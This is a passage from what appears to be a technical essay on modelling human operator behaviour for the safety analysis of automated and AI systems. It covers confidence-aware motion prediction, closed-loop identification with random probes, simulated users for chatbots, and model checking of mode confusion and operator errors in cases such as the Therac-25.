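$Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person, including its later consequences. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly value affects choice. All actions are equally likely at $\beta = 0$, and the best action becomes almost certain as $\beta$ grows.

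If the operator has two actions with values 1 and 0, the worse one has probability $1/(1+e^{\beta})$, which is 0.12 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.38 at $\beta = 0.5$. A bound that includes every action with a probability of at least 0.15 therefore excludes the worse action at $\beta = 2$ but includes it at $\beta = 0.5$. The cutoff is at $\beta \approx 1.73$. An engineer who estimates $\beta$ slightly too high could therefore remove a dangerous action from the analysis.

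A suitable cut-off also depends on how many good actions there are. With ten equally good actions, each has a probability of 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.15 would exclude all of them. The scale of $Q$ matters too, because doubling every value has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ estimated for one task therefore can't be assumed to suit another.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this model to predict where a person will walk near a small drone. The value of a step is minus the total distance the person would walk by taking that step and then going straight to the goal. For someone 5 metres from the goal, the total is 5 metres if they first step one metre straight ahead, and 6.1 metres if they first step one metre to the side. With distances in metres and $\beta = 10$, the sideways step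 is about 59,000 times less likely than the step ahead. At $\beta = 0.05$, the two are almost equally likely.

A person might step sideways for a good reason, such as coffee spilled on the floor. If the drone's model doesn't include the spill, the detour looks irrational. Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ as a measure of how well the model explains the person's behaviour and call it *model confidence*, whereas researchers traditionally read it as a measure of how rational the person is.

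### Widening the bound when predictions fail

If $\beta$ measures confidence, it should fall when the person does something the model considers unlikely. Fisac and colleagues keep a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten possible values and update it after every observed action:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(a_t \mid \beta)\, b_t(\beta).$$

Values of $\beta$ that made the observed action more likely gain weight. The method also lets old observations fade, so confidence can recover.

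In the two-action example, suppose the system initially assigns a probability of 95 percent to $\beta = 2$ and 5 percent to $\beta = 0.5$. The worse action then has a probability of 0.13, below the cut-off of 0.15, so the bound excludes it. If the person takes that action once, the probability of $\beta = 2$ falls to 86 percent, the probability of the worse action rises to 0.16, and the bound includes it.

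A single unexpected action widened the bound, but only after the person had stepped outside it. Confidence-aware prediction can therefore prepare a system for the next unexpected action but not for the first. It is most useful when a harmless deviation comes before a dangerous one, as when a car starts to turn before it crosses another lane.

To test their method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated drone that updated its confidence. They compared it with two drones whose confidence stayed fixed, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that the drones had no information about, the drone that updated its confidence generally kept a greater distance and arrived sooner than the other two. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept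 a similar distance but was several seconds faster.

The gains in safety and speed are encouraging, but the people were recorded, so they couldn't react to the drone. The method also assumes that people don't react. That may be acceptable for a small drone in a large room, but it would be a poor assumption for two cars that are each waiting for the other to move.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses the predicted probabilities of a person's actions only to discard actions whose probability is below a cut-off $\delta$, and treats all the remaining actions as equally possible. The method tracks how the robot's belief about the person's goal would change with each step, instead of estimating confidence. Without this tracking, the person could pick a new goal at every step of the prediction. The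 method tolerates wrong probabilities as long as every action the person is reasonably likely to take stays above the cut-off.

*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) reports a test of this method with a small wheeled robot and a real pedestrian. The robot's model contained two possible goals, but the person walked to a point midway between them. When the robot relied on the full probabilities, it kept predicting that the person would turn towards one of the goals, and it collided with the person. When it allowed for every possible movement, it swerved so far that it left the test area. With the cut-off, it corrected its course early and passed safely.

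In simulations where people strayed from the direct path by varying amounts, the region predicted with the cut-off was about 45 percent as large as the worst-case region. The added protection still required a region about twice the size of the one predicted from the full probabilities.

A robot can need more time to correct a wrong assumption about a person than a car at an intersection usually has. Bansal and colleagues calculated how long a robot that was 90 percent sure a person was moving at random would need to become 90 percent sure that the person was walking straight ahead. It took between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds, depending on how informative the person's steps were.

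Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply the idea of model confidence to a neural network, Trajectron++, which predicts how nearby drivers will steer and accelerate. Its prediction is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$. When confidence $\beta$ falls below 1, they widen the curve:

$$a^{H} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu,\ \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\right).$$

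At their lowest setting, $\beta = 0.03$, the curve is almost six times as wide as the original. They then use an interval around the mean as the action bound and compute every position the other car could reach in the next three seconds.

They tested this on two recorded traffic scenes, with a simulated automated car approaching at 21 metres per second. In one scene, a driver made a U-turn from the far right lane. With fixed confidence, the automated car detected the danger 10.49 metres before the stop line. Even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s², it needed 22 metres to stop, so it crashed. With updated confidence, it detected the danger 52.46 metres before the line and stopped at a moderate 4.2 m/s². In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign. Updating the confidence increased the detection distance from 5.83 to 47.8 metres and again prevented a crash.

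These are large improvements, but Nakamura and Bansal picked the two scenes because the predictor was likely to fail in them, and they tuned the lowest confidence value by hand on the same scenes. The results don't show how often the car would brake for no reason in ordinary traffic.

The interval is also narrow. At full confidence, it contains only 7.5 percent of the predicted probability for each control, and even at the lowest confidence it covers only about 41 percent of the original curve. They chose this setting because it gave regions similar to those from random sampling of the network's predictions, and they warn that higher values may make the car too cautious. A driver who holds the wheel at the edge of even a narrow interval for three seconds can end up far from the predicted path, so the resulting region may be reasonable. But the driver's action at any one moment will often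 fall outside the interval, so the interval is not the strict bound that a guarantee requires.

### How much pessimism is enough

Wide bounds are safer in theory, but they can make a system useless. In one of Bajcsy's simulations, an automated car that planned for the worst case abandoned a merge into traffic, even though the other driver was willing to let it in. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and *liveness*, the ability to get anything done. Their drone accepted a predicted collision probability of up to 1 percent, which would be far too high for a car. A stricter limit would force the car to avoid more of the road.

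Narrow bounds on the operator's behaviour leave out rare actions, which are often involved in accidents. These actions may be more common in some situations than in others, so a designer cannot assume that they pose a small, constant risk. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor that set off MCAS also set off alerts that made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong. A bound based on how pilots respond to a single, clear problem was therefore most likely to be wrong when the aircraft depended on it.

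This is a strong reason to set the bound using behaviour observed during failures, including confused behaviour, but not to allow for every possible action at all times. Bajcsy and Fisac want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour, but they also want "appropriate" pessimism, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such pessimism into models learned from data.

Confidence-aware prediction is a partial compromise, since the system is cautious only when it has evidence that its model of the person is failing. But it can't help if the person's first deviation from the model is fatal, or if the system can't observe the deviation. A car's sensors can detect another car starting to turn, for example, but MCAS had no way to detect that its pilots were confused.

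Designers can also change the machine to tolerate a wider bound. The NTSB cites a widely accepted aviation principle that a system should limit the consequences of any human error. If an automatic function can move the stabilizer only a little, or only once, the analysis can allow for pilots who respond late or wrongly and still show that the aircraft stays under control. But this limit weakens the function, which may no longer do the job it was designed for.

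## The data needed to model human responses

Estimates of what an operator may do must come from data. Logs of people using the AI are the obvious source, but even millions of sessions may not be enough to determine how people respond to the AI, because the AI chose its outputs in response to those same people. Control engineers encountered this problem long before AI, and they use the term *closed-loop identification* for estimating how one part of a system behaves while feedback is acting on it.

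### A log that gives the wrong sign

Suppose an AI coach advises drivers on their speed. Let $y$ be how far a driver is above the target speed, in km/h, and let $u$ be the advice, so that $u = -10$ means "slow down by 10". The driver follows a fraction $g$ of the advice. Without any advice, the driver would be $v$ above the target, and $v$ varies with mood and traffic. The coach advises a correction of $K$ times the excess speed:

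$$y = g\,u + v, \qquad u = -K y.$$

With $g = 0.5$ and $K = 2$, a driver who would otherwise go 10 km/h too fast settles at 5 km/h too fast, because the coach advises slowing by 10 km/h and the driver does half of that. A driver who would otherwise go 6 km/h too slow settles at 3 km/h too slow, with advice to speed up by 6 km/h.

An analyst now regresses $y$ on $u$, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts speed from advice. Every record obeys the coach's own rule, $u = -Ky$, so every record lies on the line $y = -u/K$. The slope is

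$$-\frac{1}{K} = -0.5,$$

although the true response is $+0.5$. The log seems to show that advice to slow down makes drivers speed up, because only drivers who are already too fast receive it. The slope does not depend on $g$ at all. Drivers who ignored the coach completely would produce the same line, and a million more records would all fall on it too.

### Adding a probe

The coach can break this pattern by adding a random amount $r$ to its advice, chosen independently of anything the driver does. Engineers call this a *probe*. The advice becomes $u = -Ky + r$, and solving the two equations gives

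$$y = \frac{g\,r + v}{1+gK}, \qquad u = \frac{r - K v}{1+gK}.$$

The advice now varies partly because of the probe and partly because of the driver's own inclinations, which the coach is still reacting to. Ordinary regression mixes the two. If $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of $r$ and $v$, the slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(y,u)}{\operatorname{var}(u)} = \frac{g\,\sigma_r^2 - K\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_r^2 + K^2\sigma_v^2}.$$

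With equal variances, the slope is $(0.5 - 2)/(1 + 4) = -0.3$, which still has the wrong sign. The slope is a weighted average of the true response $g$ and the misleading value $-1/K$. In this example, the probe would need more than four times the variance of $v$ to make the slope positive, and 76 times that variance to raise it to 0.45.

In *Closed-Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) derive a similar average for power grids, where the current drawn by a load, such as a group of motors, both depends on the voltage and affects it. If the disturbances come mostly from inside the load, the measurements describe the rest of the network instead of the load. Engineers had avoided the problem by using data from large outside disturbances, such as short circuits, but these are rare.

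A better estimator avoids the need for a huge probe. The analyst can look only at the part of the speed and the part of the advice that move with $r$:

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(y,r)}{\operatorname{cov}(u,r)} = \frac{g\,\sigma_r^2/(1+gK)}{\sigma_r^2/(1+gK)} = g = 0.5.$$

Statisticians call $r$, used this way, an *instrument*. It must be unrelated to $v$ and affect the driver only through the advice. The same records give −0.3 or 0.5 depending on the estimator, but without the probe, no estimator could have found $g$ unless the analyst already knew something about $v$. The developer must also log $r$ separately, because the random part can't be recovered from the final advice alone.

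A smaller probe disturbs people less but requires more data. The standard error of the instrument's estimate is roughly $(1+gK)\,\sigma_v/(\sigma_r\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ independent observations. With equal variances, 400 observations give a standard error of 0.1. A probe a tenth as large requires 40,000 observations for the same precision.

### How much variation is enough

Real operators also respond to earlier outputs, so a probe has to vary in enough ways over time. The usual requirement is *persistent excitation*. A signal is persistently exciting of order $L$ if no fixed linear rule relates the values in every run of $L$ consecutive values. A constant signal reaches only order 1, because each value equals the one before. A sine wave reaches order 2, because any two consecutive values determine the next. A long enough random sequence reaches any order an engineer is likely to need.

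In *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, De Persis and Tesi (2019) call an input sequence persistently exciting of order $L$ if the matrix whose columns are its successive windows of $L$ values has linearly independent rows. For a linear system with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, an input sequence of order $n+1$ is enough to recover the system's equations exactly, as long as the inputs can influence every state variable, the state is measurable and there is no noise. This means the inputs must vary independently of one another and of the state, for long enough to reveal every way the system's past affects its later behavior.

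Modelling a system's responses can take very little data. De Persis and Tesi simulated an unstable chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs, for which the minimum is 14 time steps of data. They used data from 15 steps with random inputs to design a controller that stabilised it. By contrast, *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals* (Cao and Wang, 2025) considers a system with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, where a fixed feedback rule chooses every input from the current state. It shows that the data then contain at most $n$ independent directions of variation, however long the record, while identification requires $n+m$.

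Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) prove in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* that natural noise is enough to identify a common class of linear models without a probe, if the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, relative to the system. But the model must have the right form, including for the noise. There is no agreed form for modeling a person's attention or trust, so a sufficiently varied probe is a safer choice.

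Long experiments can be a problem too, because people get tired and machines wear out. Cao and Wang show that several short records can together meet the condition even if none does so alone. This suggests testing people in many short sessions with breaks. However, the theory assumes that the same system produced every record. Records from two different drivers break that assumption, as do records from one driver before and after a run of false alarms.

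### A controller that needed new data

Even data collected with a probe may not suit the next controller. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes a sugar mill in Queensland, Australia, where heavy rollers crush cane that arrives through a chute. Two simple feedback controllers adjusted the speed of the mill and a flap at the bottom of the chute. They reacted too slowly when the variety of cane changed, so the chute kept filling up or running empty.

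To design a faster controller, the engineers added random signals to both inputs while the old controllers stayed on. The signals were large, at 30 percent of full scale for the speed and 20 percent for the flap, because smaller ones would have disappeared among the disturbances from the cane. They fitted a model and designed a new controller, but it performed disappointingly. The model was accurate only for slow changes, the range in which the old controllers had worked.

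A second controller based on the same model also failed its trial. But it was designed to react faster than the original ones, so an experiment with it in place produced more useful data. The engineers threw out the older data and fitted a new model to the new data, and the mill adopted the resulting controller.

The experiments also disproved the engineers' assumption that closing the flap directly reduced the torque on the rollers, which one of the old controllers relied on. The engineers' models kept showing no such effect, so they switched off the feedback for about eight minutes and moved the flap. The torque hardly changed. The old arrangement had worked for years because the flap affected the torque slowly and indirectly, through the other controller. An AI assistant could similarly get good results for years while its designers misunderstand how people respond to it.

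### Randomising what the AI does

An AI that works with people can probe their responses by choosing at random among acceptable outputs. For example, a collision warning could come a few tenths of a second earlier or later, and a chatbot could either ask a question or give an answer.

The designer of an experiment has to decide what to randomise. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) treats the AI's policy as what researchers control, and notes that one policy can produce many conversations, even from the same opening. Assigning whole policies at random therefore measures a policy's effect on the entire exchange. To measure how people respond to a particular message, researchers need to randomise at that point in the conversation, because by then the AI is reacting to what the user has already written.

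Language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the developer records the probabilities, this randomness can help show how users respond to different replies without a separate experiment. The evidence is probably weak, because replies sampled from one policy tend to be similar and so reveal little about how users would react to a very different reply.

Driving data have the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that passively recorded logs do not uniquely determine how other drivers would respond if the automated car acted differently. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) explains that giving a model the car's action as an extra input doesn't solve this by itself. For example, a car might creep forward at a left turn only when oncoming drivers already seem willing to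 yield. A model trained on these recordings could treat creeping forward as the cause of the yielding.

### Dangerous situations

Safety depends most on situations that logs rarely contain. Suppose a certain hazard arises on one trip in 10,000, and the AI varies its output on one trip in 20. The two coincide on average once in 200,000 trips, and a useful estimate of how people respond to the variation during the hazard needs many such cases. Data from ordinary trips can't replace them, because people may respond differently in an emergency, much as the F-14 pilot did near the refuelling basket.

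The direct solution would be to create more hazards, but this is often unethical. Researchers can reasonably give shoppers an unhelpful assistant, but they can't randomly withhold collision warnings from drivers on public roads to measure the effect on crashes. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) raises a milder form of this concern about chatbots, since live experiments expose real users to unvalidated policies.

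Informed consent is only a partial solution, because a driver who agrees to an experiment cannot consent for nearby pedestrians. Consent can also change the response that researchers want to measure, because people who know that some warnings are deliberately false may trust all warnings less.

A designer can limit the size of the probe instead. Hu and colleagues propose a method that calculates each probe so that its effect on the system's output stays within set limits, and sends no probe when that is impossible. This allows the experiment to run during normal operation. But the method predicts the effect using the model being estimated, so with a person in the loop the limits would be least reliable at the start. A small probe in normal conditions also reveals little about behaviour near the kind of cliff that test pilots describe.

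Designers will need to combine small variations in normal use with larger ones in a simulator. The emergency-vehicle study described earlier used a simulator to give drivers false alerts that would have been hard to justify on a real road. But participants in a simulator know they can't get hurt, and the simulation may leave out something important, as Boeing's did with the cockpit alerts. Where the data are this limited, the action bound should stay wide.

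### The same person over time, and different people

A single measurement can't show whether a driver has always reacted slowly or has become slower because of false alarms. Researchers therefore need to measure the same person repeatedly, and sometimes without the AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) finds that people's later unaided behaviour in a diagnostic task depended on how the AI assistance had been delivered. The data couldn't show whether people had become better at telling cases apart or just more willing to give one of the answers. This difference matters for a safety analysis because a doctor who reports disease more often will catch more cases even without becoming more skilled.

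Averages across people can also mislead. Suppose half of the drivers in the earlier example follow the coach's advice fully ($g = 1$) and half ignore it ($g = 0$). The instrument gives $g = 0.25$ when applied to all of them together, which is below the true average of 0.5 because the coach partly cancels the probe for drivers who respond to it. If every driver would otherwise go 10 km/h too fast, this value correctly predicts an average excess of 6.7 km/h, but half of the drivers are 3.3 km/h over the target and the other half are still 10 km/h over. An action bound has to include the second group, so the data must show how people differ, with enough observations of each person to tell lasting differences from chance.

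### Fresh data after the AI changes

A model of how people respond to an AI can fail under a new AI policy for two reasons. The model may mix people's responses with the effects of the old policy, as when the fitted slope is $-1/K$, which a better experiment fixes. People may also respond differently because the policy changed, just as pilots in the crossover model adapt to the dynamics of the aircraft they fly. In that case, new data must be collected under the new policy.

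Developers may not notice that the policy has changed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) followed conversations with an AI companion over four weeks and found that the chatbot's responses drifted, although the mix of users' vulnerable states did not detectably change. With that mix held fixed, one category of chatbot response still fell by about 6 percentage points. The analysis could not rule out that users disclosed more within each state. Even so, a model of human responses fitted in the first week would have described reactions to a somewhat different chatbot from the one people were using later.

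Several recent studies measure how well models of users work with an AI they were not trained on. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned shopping tasks to a helpful AI assistant or a deliberately unhelpful one in an 80:20 ratio. The study collected 4,146 conversations from 897 paid participants, who had signed a consent form. The unhelpful assistant more than doubled participants' reported frustration.

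Such data make it possible to test whether a *simulated user*, a program that plays the person, reacts realistically to an assistant unlike the one in its training data. Meshi and colleagues call this *counterfactual validation*. All the simulated users they tested fell short of realistic behaviour, but those that drew on recorded conversations adapted better to the unfamiliar assistant than one that relied only on written instructions.

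Tennenholtz and colleagues identify one cause of such failures. Developers often label each finished conversation, for example as "user ends up frustrated", and train a simulated user to reproduce the person's messages given that label. But the AI in those conversations may have caused the frustration. In their example, an AI recommends one of two products at random. One sells 80 percent of the time when recommended and the other 20 percent, so half of the logged conversations end in a purchase. A new AI that always recommends the better product would sell it 80 percent of the time, but the simulated user still predicts 50 percent. The prediction depends on the old AI's policy, much as the estimate in the driving example depended on $K$.

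They then trained simulated users on conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested them with four others. The results for one very terse assistant show how badly the standard method can fail:

| | Words per turn | Messages with negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 11.7 | 11.9% |
| Standard simulated user | 25.4 | 26.8% |
| Improved simulated user | 11.8 | 12.2% |

The standard method's errors also grew as conversations continued. Across the four assistants, the variance in how much simulated users wrote was 1.8 times the variance among human users in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in those with six or more turns. The improved version estimates the user's state at each turn from what has happened so far, and also receives a description of the assistant. It kept the variance within 7 percent of the human variance. However, all the assistants sold footwear, and matching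 the length and tone of messages is easier than predicting whether someone will follow dangerous advice.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), volunteers used hints written by a language model to judge whether short texts came from a person or an AI. Shu and colleagues trained a response model on 21,263 of these decisions, then used it as the reward for training another language model to write hints that would lead people to the right answer. Afterward, they froze the response model and compared its predictions with 11,774 new decisions, which people made with hints from four newly trained language models.

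The response model's average error was 4.5 percentage points across the four models and two types of text, which is good for predictions about new policies. But its largest overestimate was for the hints trained against it. It predicted that people would be right 71.2 percent of the time with those hints, and they were right 63.7 percent of the time. People had scored 51.3 percent with the original hints, so the real gain was about 12 points instead of the predicted 20.

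An error in this direction is expected, because the training favours hints that the response model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. For one of the other language models, which had not been trained against the response model, its predictions were too pessimistic by 6 points. A developer who optimises an AI against a model of its users should therefore expect that model to exaggerate the benefit, and should check the result with new people. The problem could grow if the developer repeats the cycle on each new set of reactions.

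Synthetic decisions were a poor substitute for human ones in this study. When Shu and colleagues prompted a language model to act as a participant, it was right 76.4 percent of the time with the original hints, while people were right 51.3 percent of the time. With hints trained on these synthetic decisions, people were right only 55.1 percent of the time.

In traffic simulation, researchers test a similar change by letting outside planning software drive the automated car while a learned model controls everyone else. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports that its score for physically feasible movement fell from 94.89 to 89.38 with one outside planner and to 88.05 with another. The drop is modest, but a simulated driver can move feasibly and still respond unlike a person. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) proposes measures that focus on the road users who affect the automated car, which is closer to what a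 safety analysis needs.

### What large behavioural datasets contain

The largest collections of human decisions come from psychology. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). Researchers used this dataset to train Centaur, a language model that predicts what participants will choose. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of Centaur, still praises the work of putting so many experiments into a common format.

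Psych-101 meets some of the requirements well. It covers many people, and unlike ordinary usage logs, it comes from experiments that deliberately varied what participants saw. Each record also contains a participant's whole session (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026), so a model can use that person's earlier choices to predict later ones. The same paper cautions that hidden regularities in the data may explain part of Centaur's success.

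However, the choices in Psych-101 come from psychology experiments in which nobody was in physical danger, not from people responding to an AI assistant that adapts to them over weeks. A model would have to transfer what it learned to a very different setting. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* tested transfer by training fourteen models of different sizes. Model size did not limit predictions within Psych-101, but larger models did better on data unlike it. High accuracy on the dataset's own experiments is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will predict responses to a new AI.

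Datasets in which people face an AI are much smaller. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses 10,050 human decisions from bargaining, negotiation, persuasion and simple strategic games, about a thousandth as many as Psych-101 contains. In most of the games, the interface gave the AI opponent a human name, such as "Alice", and participants didn't know it was an AI. Hiding the AI is sensible for studying strategy, but the data then leave out the effect of people's trust or distrust of AI, which can determine whether an operator follows a warning. A designer can get a starting model from a general dataset, but still has to estimate that effect using data from people who know they are using the specific AI.

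## Exhaustive checking of operator and machine as discrete systems

Once engineers have a model of what an operator may do, they can sometimes check every sequence of events that the operator and the machine could produce together. The main technique, *model checking*, needs a finite number of states, so it suits autopilot modes, button presses and alerts better than speeds and distances.

### A missed mode change

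In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) explains the method with an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain armed the altitude capture, a function that levels the aircraft off at a selected altitude. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to a level-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of the level-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet ("Oops, it didn't arm"), and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

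This is a case of *mode confusion*, in which the machine is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes. A simplified version needs only two autopilot modes, climb and level-off. Each state of the model combines the mode $m$, whether the capture is armed ($a$), and whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude ($b$). The pilot's *mental model*, their understanding of how the machine works, determines how $b$ changes. This pilot thinks the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude, and a new climb rate only changes how fast it gets there.

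The *transitions* are the ways in which the state can change:

| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms the capture in climb mode | $a$ becomes true | $b$ becomes true |
| Aircraft nears the altitude with the capture armed | Mode becomes level-off, $a$ becomes false | None, because the pilot misses the change |
| Pilot sets a climb rate | Mode becomes climb | None |

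The aircraft will in fact level off if the capture is armed or the level-off mode is on. The pilot's expectation should always match this:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(b \leftrightarrow (a \lor m = \text{level-off})\bigr).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "in every state of every possible run". It comes from *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Another operator, $\mathbf{F}$, means "eventually", so $\mathbf{G}(\text{alert} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{response})$ requires a response at some point after every alert.

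The model checker begins with the initial state, applies every possible transition, and adds any new states to a list. It repeats this for each state on the list until no new ones appear. Here the search has to end, because the three variables have only eight combinations. If a state violates the property, the checker prints the path that led there, called a *counterexample*:

| Event | Mode | Armed | Pilot expects level-off | Aircraft will level off |
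|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Level-off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot sets a climb rate | Climb | No | Yes | **No** |

Now suppose the cockpit has a light that is on only while the capture is armed, and the pilot updates $b$ to match the light before every action. When the pilot is about to set the climb rate, the light is off, so they know the aircraft will keep climbing unless they arm the capture again. The search then reaches only three states, and the property holds in all of them.

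This proof assumes that the pilot always looks at the light. The simulator's display already had an indicator that went blank when the capture disarmed, but the captain had only a tenth of a second to notice it. A safer repair is to change the autopilot so that the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. That also removes the counterexample, even if the pilot never looks.

Repairs need checking too. In Rushby's full model, which has four modes, a similar repair that other researchers had proposed caused a new mismatch, because holding the current altitude now disarmed the capture. Undoing that part of the repair exposed another mismatch, which occurred when the pilot pressed the arming button a second time during the level-off. After one more change, the checker searched the model's seven states in 0.23 seconds and found no errors.

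Rushby doesn't claim that the model matches the real autopilot. The argument for such simple models is that searching them completely tends to reveal more problems than testing part of the real system. This is a good reason to use them to find faults, but a weaker reason to trust them when the search finds none.

### What researchers have checked

*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews the field. The simplest studies leave out the operator and check only the interface. In one, researchers proved that the user of a syringe pump could get from any of its 54 interface states to any other. In another, researchers found that an infusion pump didn't always display a delivery message while it was delivering medicine, because a function key could replace the message with a different one. These checks can handle fairly large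 interfaces but can't show whether a person would be confused.

Other studies add the operator's knowledge to the model. For example, someone who uses call waiting expects to be able to put any caller on hold. A model of a telephone system revealed a dangerous exception, in which a person who puts one caller on hold to phone the emergency services can't then put that call on hold to return to the first caller.

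A *task model* describes what the operator does to reach a goal. Human factors engineers already write such models when they design procedures and training. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) presents a notation that breaks each activity into smaller ones and finally into single actions, such as pressing a button. Conditions determine when an activity can start, repeat and end. At any moment, each activity is ready, executing or done, so a program can translate the model into states and transitions.

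The review describes how this approach uncovered a problem with a simple cruise control. The driver turns it on, then accelerates to get ahead of a merging car. When a traffic light turns red, the driver takes their foot off the accelerator. The car slows only to the cruise speed and runs the light. The driver has followed the task model throughout, and the cruise control has worked as designed.

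*Cognitive models* also represent how people choose their goals and actions, so they can produce users' mistakes without the analyst adding them. In one model of a cash machine, users walked away once they had their money and left their card behind. The researchers proved that returning the card before the cash solved the problem. Cognitive models can explain why a mistake happens, but they are harder to build. The review found no study that compared them directly with task models.

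### Generating the operator's mistakes

A task model usually describes correct behaviour, so a proof based on it doesn't cover mistakes. Allowing every possible action would cover them all, but few useful systems would pass verification. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) describes a program that changes the task model so that at each step the operator may do the correct action, skip it, repeat it or do any other available action. A counter limits the number of mistakes in a run, so the action bound depends on how many the operator has already made.

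They tried this on a simple model of a radiation therapy machine, based loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times the beam current and needs a *spreader* in the beam's path to weaken it. Without the spreader, the dose can be lethal, so the property to check is

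$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{beam fires} \land \text{power at X-ray level} \land \text{spreader out of place}).$$

The operator presses X or E to choose a mode, checks the treatment data on the screen and confirms them, then waits until the beam is ready and presses B to fire. With no mistakes, the property held. The check covered 1,648 states in 0.9 seconds. With one mistake allowed, the checker took 44 seconds to find a counterexample:

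1. The operator wants the electron beam but presses X. The power goes to the X-ray level and the spreader moves into place.
2. The operator sees the wrong data on the screen and goes back.
3. The operator presses E. The spreader moves out of place, but the power hasn't dropped yet.
4. The operator confirms the data, the machine indicates that the beam is ready, and the operator presses B. The beam fires at X-ray power without the spreader.

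The operator noticed the mistake and corrected it by following the procedure, but the machine was too slow to keep up with the correction. No other single mistake could cause this failure. When Bolton and colleagues excluded that one wrong key press, the original machine passed.

They then changed the machine so that it would not indicate readiness until the power was at the correct level. With one mistake allowed, the new design passed a check of 114,708 states in 47 seconds, about 70 times as many states as in the check without mistakes. It also passed with up to four mistakes allowed.

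The number of states grew roughly exponentially with the number of mistakes the operator could make. In a separate benchmark, checking a task with only two actions exhausted 16 GB of memory when the operator could make eight mistakes and choose from 16 actions. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend starting with one mistake and adding more for as long as the computer can complete the check.

A bigger weakness for safety is that the method doesn't model time. It can't represent an action that comes too early or too late, and the counterexample doesn't show how quickly the operator would have to act for the beam to fire at the wrong power. The checker also abandons any run in which the task model gives the operator no next step, although real people would try something, as the 737 MAX crews did when the aircraft behaved unexpectedly.

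### Learning a driver model and computing a controller

Engineers can also learn the operator's part of the model from simulations. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, do this for a driver who is following another car, then use a computer to find a safe controller. ("HCPS" stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people share control with machines.)

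The analysis starts with a simulated driver built in ACT-R, a general model of human perception, memory and decision-making. In steps of about 50 milliseconds, the driver observes the time headway, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed, and chooses an acceleration.

This driver is too complex to check exhaustively, so an algorithm called L* builds a small automaton that imitates it. L* presents the driver with sequences of headways, each rounded to one of four levels, and records the responses. It then treats two histories as leaving the driver in the same state if they lead to the same responses in every continuation tried. For example, at level 1 the driver chose an acceleration of 0 if the previous level had also been 1, but braked at −3 if it had been 2, so these two histories need separate states.

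When the table of responses is complete enough, L* builds an automaton and compares it with the simulated driver on random sequences. If their responses differ, L* adds the new evidence to the table and builds another automaton. The final automaton had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level. Because L* generates its own sequences, it can explore situations that are rare in driving logs, but the behavior it learns there is only as realistic as ACT-R's simulation of the driver.

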